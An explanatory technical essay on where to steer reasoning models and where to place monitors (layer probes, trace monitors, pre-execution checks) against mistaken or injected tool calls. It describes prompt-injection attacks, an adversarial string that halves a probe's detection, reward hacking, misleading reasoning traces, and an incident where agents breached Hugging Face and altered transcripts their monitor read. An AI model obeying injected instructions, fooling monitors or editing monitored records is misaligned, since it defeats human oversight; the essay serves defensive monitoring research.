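A developer using a steering vector to stop Qwen3-4B from making the mistaken call to `set_volume` would naturally start at the end of the prompt or the opening of the trace, because changing a word there can influence the words after it. This fails if the model can use the request to form the same leaning again. In the prompt-injection experiments of Wen and colleagues, a single replacement at the last prompt token lost most of its effect when reasoning was turned on. Applying the vector at every token deals with that problem but distorts the reasoning, as the invented justifications in the tool-call experiments show.

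Steering early also fails when the direction was extracted at a different stage. The phase-steering study needed a separate direction for each phase, and a vector extracted at the last prompt token may represent something else in the middle of a calculation.

Late in the trace, the better choice is a sentence that names the desired action, such as replying in words, because vague changes do little. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers after the commitment boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same. Any answer the trace has already stated should be removed first. In *SteerSearch* (2026), which gives a search agent new instructions mid-response, leaving a completed answer to the old question in the trace did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning.

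A sentence inserted late in the reasoning changes the action less reliably if the model goes on to check it, and larger models seem less likely to follow a closing line that contradicts their reasoning. A wrong sentence is just as effective as a correct one, so a developer who inserts corrections automatically needs to be more accurate than the model in the cases where the corrections apply.

Changing a single token can also lead to a very different outcome. Bigelow and colleagues found that such tokens include punctuation marks, which nobody would pick by reading the text. Finding them takes a lot of resampling, and their positions apply only to the resampled response.

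Which layer to edit depends on how far away the action is. If the next token decides between a call and a reply, a layer at or just above the one where replacements begin to work is sensible to try first. If hundreds of reasoning tokens come first, the edit must be at a layer low enough to affect later tokens, but high enough that the model has already computed what the edit is meant to change.

The band of layers where steering works reliably can be narrow. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) steered how long reasoning models think and found one group of layers that gave reliable control. Comparable groups elsewhere worked less well, and extending the edit to neighbouring layers made the models' language more likely to break down. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models towards a chosen answer before the models wrote it. They searched only the middle 80% of layers, which mostly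 explains why the best layer was always one of the middle layers. For several models, steering worked best at the question mark token.

Whichever of these rules is used, the edit still needs to be tested on the intended action. The test should let the model finish its response and count both the mistaken calls the edit prevents and the correct calls it blocks. It should also include runs that continue from the same token without the edit. If 30% of the unedited runs avoid the call and 35% of the edited runs do, the edit has changed very little.

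## Where to place a monitor

A monitor only has to detect a bad action in time for something else to stop it, so unlike an intervention, it doesn't need to change what the model does. A developer could look for signs of a mistaken `set_volume` call at a layer within one forward pass, at a token within the reasoning trace, or after the call is written but before it runs. The choice of layer mostly affects accuracy, because a forward pass takes a fraction of a second and the program can wait for it to finish. To get more time to react, the developer has to read at an earlier token.

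### At a layer

Wen and colleagues found in a patching sweep that layer 24 of 36 had the most influence over whether Qwen3-4B obeyed an injected instruction. To test whether that layer is also the best place to detect attacks, they trained linear classifiers to separate attacks from harmless queries, using 100 harmless queries full of words typical of attacks. They also disguised some attacks in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, as in "1nj3ct".

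| Layer | AUROC | Leetspeak attacks detected | Runs flipped by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.888 | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| 24 | 0.993 | 100% | 90.5% |
| 36 | 0.892 | 100% | 88.1% |

The classifier at layer 24 also caught every attack in four other disguises. An off-the-shelf text classifier had an AUROC of only 0.709 on the same undisguised queries.

Wen and colleagues' classifier detects attacks best at layer 24, which they conclude is because that layer holds the model's decision to comply. But the classifier, like their earlier probe, detects attacks, and the model resisted most of them, so it can't be detecting a decision to comply. Patching also works almost as well at layer 36 as at layer 24, yet detection at layer 36 is hardly better than at layer 1. The disguise test separates layer 1 from the other two layers but doesn't favour layer 24 over layer 36.

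A simpler explanation is that layers about two thirds of the way up represent what a text means, while the first layers are still close to its spelling and the last ones are preparing the next token. A developer who picked layer 24 for that reason, without any patching, would have got the same result. The experiment reports only three layers of one four-billion-parameter model, so layer 20 or 28 might work just as well. The ranking of layers also depends on the harmless traffic that the attacks are compared with. When that traffic was ordinary customer questions, a classifier at layer 1 separated the undisguised attacks perfectly.

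Detecting an attack on an agent is a different task from predicting whether the agent will obey it. When Wen and colleagues hid instructions in the results of tool calls, probes detected them perfectly from the first layer. But a probe predicting whether Mistral-7B would obey them reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, which is little better than guessing.

Relying on a single layer also gives an attacker a target. Wen and colleagues used the model's weights to find a string of tokens that lowers the classifier's score at layer 24. Adding that string reduced the share of attacks the classifier caught from 100% to 47.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the model still complied. The text classifier's detection rate fell only from 62.5% to 60.0%.

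Developers may be able to monitor every layer instead of choosing one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on Claude Sonnet 4 that read different numbers of layers. The probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. A linear probe reuses states that the model has already computed, so reading every layer takes almost no extra computation.

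### In the reasoning trace

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reading the trace might reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity, the working-memory argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their intentions (such as "Let's hack") even when they don't have to. Propensity is less dependable because training could remove it, for instance by rewarding traces that look harmless.

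If a model settles on an action before it reasons, it didn't need the trace to choose that action, so a monitor can rely only on the model's propensity to reveal its reasoning there. This applies to the choice between `set_volume` and a reply. It applies much less to a cyberattack, because a model that settles on the goal at once may still need thousands of tokens to work out the steps. A text monitor can therefore still be useful after early commitment to a goal if carrying out the goal takes long reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accordingly calls for developers to establish that their models can't cause catastrophes through single forward passes.

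When a model commits to an action late in its reasoning, a monitor that reads only the first half of the trace may find nothing wrong because the model has not yet chosen the action. Reading the whole trace solves this, but only if the program delays the action until the monitor has finished.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how closely the text of a reasoning trace tracks the model's internal state. They divided traces into steps and applied the logit lens after each one. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to 91.6% for another on exam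 questions.

The two measures can disagree even when the model has not committed early, so this does not mean that a text monitor would be wrong 38% of the time. A trace counts as having reached the correct option as soon as it mentions it, even if it is only considering it. The lens shows predictions for the next token, so the answer can have a low probability simply because the model is about to begin another sentence. On the exam questions, agreement for Qwen2.5 was 89.5% with 7 billion parameters, 19.3% with 14 billion and 89.7% with 32 billion. These differences seem to come more from how the models format their text than from when they decide.

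Li and colleagues also sorted the mismatches with a set of detectors. In 58.0% of the detections, the lens reading hardly changed from one step to the next, which they interpret as the model continuing to write after it has settled. The clearest sign of early commitment is the lens reading settling on the answer at least two steps before the text gives it. This made up only 1.4% of the detections, though it may occur just once in a trace.

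Changing the text gives better evidence. Replacing steps that showed only the first pattern left accuracy almost unchanged, so the answer didn't depend on them. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave answers 7.8 points more accurate than cutting at a random step, but this result is harder to interpret because a later cut leaves more finished reasoning.

A monitor can work even if some steps of a trace don't influence the answer, as long as the text shows the problem before the action goes through. On easy questions, Boppana and colleagues' text monitor lagged well behind their probe, which could matter if the final choice is the only sign of trouble. Li and colleagues found lower agreement where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and task. However, a single planning benchmark accounts for much of that relationship, and a rank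 correlation was not significant. The lower agreement is also compatible with the argument from necessity, which requires the intermediate steps to appear in the text but doesn't require the answer to appear on time.

#### Predicting an unsafe answer

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how early a monitor can predict a harmful response. They sent harmful requests to five open reasoning models whose training on mathematics and science had weakened their refusals. The reasoning traces were often misleading. In one, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave the instructions.

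Chan and colleagues had monitors predict whether the response would be safe and scored them by F1, which combines the share of safe responses that a monitor identifies with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. On complete traces from a seven-billion-parameter model, a linear probe scored 69.1, compared with 52.1 for the best text monitor in that test and 27.0 for random guessing. The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and human readers in a smaller test. One of the readers estimated that studying the 100 training examples properly would take 20 hours.

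However, on two of the five models, a text classifier did better than the probe on a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. F1 for safe responses also doesn't quite measure what an operator needs to know, which is the share of *unsafe* responses caught at a tolerable number of false alarms.

In the early-prediction test, the probe's F1 rose roughly linearly, from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace. Chan and colleagues estimate that reliable prediction takes about half the trace. On average, no single token stands out as the place for the monitor, and waiting for each extra sentence improves accuracy but leaves less warning time. They ran this test only on probes, so it doesn't show that activations give an earlier warning than the same amount of text would.

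#### A day's warning

In a long operation, the exact token at which a model settles on an action can matter very little. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its trace monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the breach, had it been running. The agents took many steps before the breach, and each was another chance for a monitor to detect the attack.

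The same incident shows that agents can tamper with the text a monitor reads. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. A trace monitor therefore needs a copy of the text that the agents can't edit.

### Before the action runs

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "commitment point" for the moment between an agent proposing an action and the program running it. This moment occurs in the program's execution, not in the network's computation, so a check there needs no lens or probe. The check works the same way whether the model settled on the action at the last prompt token or in the last sentence of its trace.

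In PROVISO's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. An attacker has planted the line "transfer to account C instead" in the invoice, and the agent proposes a payment to C. A filter that checks only the proposed call would treat it as an ordinary payment. PROVISO also checks where each part of the call came from. The amount may come from the invoice, but only the user can authorise the recipient.

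PROVISO labels text from the user or the developer as trusted, and text the agent read while working as external. A small network then compares the proposed action with both kinds of text and with an alternative, either a refusal or another way of continuing. Yan and colleagues train the network on the outcomes of past actions instead of giving it the authorisation rule directly. For the song request, the natural alternative to calling `set_volume` is a reply in words. The alternative matters because blocking an action can also do harm, for example by leaving an invoice unpaid.

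On a benchmark of individual tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones. The published rates imply 340 unsafe and 366 harmless calls, so nearly half were unsafe. If only one call in a thousand were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 14 false alarms for every unsafe call caught. In another benchmark, attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. With PROVISO, 0.28% of these attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks. The defence with the next highest completion rate managed 83.4%, but let 3.46% of attacks succeed.

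These results come from a favourable setting, because Yan and colleagues trained a separate version of PROVISO for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed to defeat it. The system compares two ways of continuing by trying both in a copy of the environment, which is impossible for many real actions. A check on proposed actions also comes too late when the text itself is harmful, as with weapon instructions that the user reads while the model is still writing them.

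### An early alarm or an accurate one

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs, 100 of which would end in a harmful call. One monitor is a probe that reads the model's state halfway through the trace. The other reads the proposed call. These figures are invented:

| | Early monitor | Late monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time before the call runs | 30 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Harmful runs flagged | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
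| Harmless runs flagged | 4,995 (5%) | about 500 (0.5%) |
| Alarms that are correct | 1.4% | 16% |

The last row depends on the base rate *b*, which is the share of runs that are harmful. With *r* for the share of harmful runs flagged and *f* for the share of harmless runs flagged,

share of correct alarms = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Harmful runs are so rare here that even the late monitor's alarms are false five times out of six. If the developer used the monitors only on suspicious accounts, where one run in ten is harmful, 61% of the early alarms and 95% of the late ones would be correct.

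The late monitor's short lead time matters only if the program runs calls without waiting for a verdict. In that case, if stopping an agent takes five seconds, the late monitor prevents no harmful calls and the early one can prevent 70. If the program waits for a verdict before running each call, the late monitor prevents 95.

Blocking every run that the early monitor flags stops about 71 good runs for each harmful one, so it makes sense only if a harmful call does more than 71 times as much harm as interrupting a good run. For the late monitor, the ratio is about 5. Adding early blocking to a working late monitor is even harder to justify. If the two make independent errors, the early monitor catches three or four of the five harmful runs that the late one misses, but also raises nearly 5,000 more false alarms.

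An early alarm is more useful when it triggers another check instead of a block. If the late monitor examined only the runs the early one flagged, it would examine 5,065 runs instead of 100,000. If the two monitors' errors were independent, the pair would catch 66 or 67 harmful runs and raise only 25 false alarms. The 30 harmful runs missed by the early monitor would never reach the second check, so a developer would want to set the first threshold low.

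Late commitment limits how accurate any early monitor can be. Suppose that halfway through the trace, 1,000 runs each have a 10% chance of ending in the harmful call, and later random draws decide which ones do. No monitor that reads the text or activations at that point can distinguish the 100 or so harmful runs from the rest. Even an ideal probe would raise about nine false alarms for every harmful run it catches in this group.

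### Activation monitors in deployed models

AI companies already combine checks that take little compute with checks that take more. In the final system built by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, a probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states as it writes, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. During a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system.

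Cunningham and colleagues trained this probe to detect harm rather than forecast it. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. Their method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can treat the opening as harmless and raise its score once harmful content appears. The developer gets somewhat less warning time but fewer false alarms.

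*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. These probes run at an earlier point, using only the prompt and one layer in the middle of the network, so they can flag a request before the model writes anything. They classify the request, so they would flag it even if the model went on to refuse. When choosing the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. Having a language model classify the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than either achieved alone, although the margins of error are wide.

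OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes. A model reviews what the probes flag, followed by an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally people. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn its reward. The internal signal it describes accompanies the cheating, which helps catch it but doesn't establish when the model decided to cheat. Neither report tests when the model commits to its response, or whether a monitor placed at that point would work better.

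Anthropic also monitors much later, by having Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it responds (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. This assessment comes too late to prevent the response, but it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

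The value of an early reading depends on what it lets a developer do. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that in models with more than 410 million parameters, output confidence detects factual errors at least as well as a probe that reads the model's state before it answers. The probe's advantage is that it can trigger a document search before the model writes anything. Using the activations to steer the model towards a correct answer failed in all seven models tested.

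*Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A company could learn a good deal about timing from runs that its monitors have already flagged. It could restart each run in a sandbox from successive sentences of its trace and record how often the harmful action follows. Comparing these rates with the point where the probe first raised an alarm would show whether the probe detects a settled action, an early leaning that the model often doesn't act on, or only the harmful text itself.
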